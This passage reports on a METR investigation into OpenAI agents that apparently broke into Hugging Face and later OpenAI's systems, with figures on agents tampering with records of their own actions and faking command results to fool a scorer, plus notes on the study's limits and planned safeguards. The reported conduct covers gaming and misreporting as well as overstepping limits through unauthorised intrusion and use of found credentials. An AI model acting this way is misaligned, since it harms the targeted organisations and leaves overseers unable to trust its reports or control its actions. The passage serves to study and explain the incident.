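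METR's figures for tampering also depend on the definition. At least 20% of the agents in its sample of about 1,300 transcripts showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. Earlier estimates were around 50%, using looser criteria that included other kinds of interference with the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made a command appear to produce a false result, and in every case METR saw, this was a small and obvious test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

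A few agents held back. A participant in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* pointed to one that called the work on Hugging Face malicious and decided to avoid it. Another agent vetoed a plan to manipulate people, though it had found the login details that helped start the attack. It apparently considered breaking into a company's computers within bounds but tricking the company's staff out of bounds, which is not where OpenAI had drawn the boundary.

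These findings have limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose the dates that outsiders could examine, and that METR did not look at the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the main model and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Forum participants also objected that OpenAI could redact the report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

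One participant blamed the benchmark and wanted OpenAI to retire it, arguing that so many impossible tasks push agents towards cheating. That pressure probably explains why the search for loopholes started. It explains what came next less well, since an agent could have reported that its task was impossible.

Clearer instructions would not have helped much, because the agents already knew that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI's planned changes include stricter limits on network access, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and further training. It also wants independent security controls, so that a flaw in one service no longer gives access to everything else.
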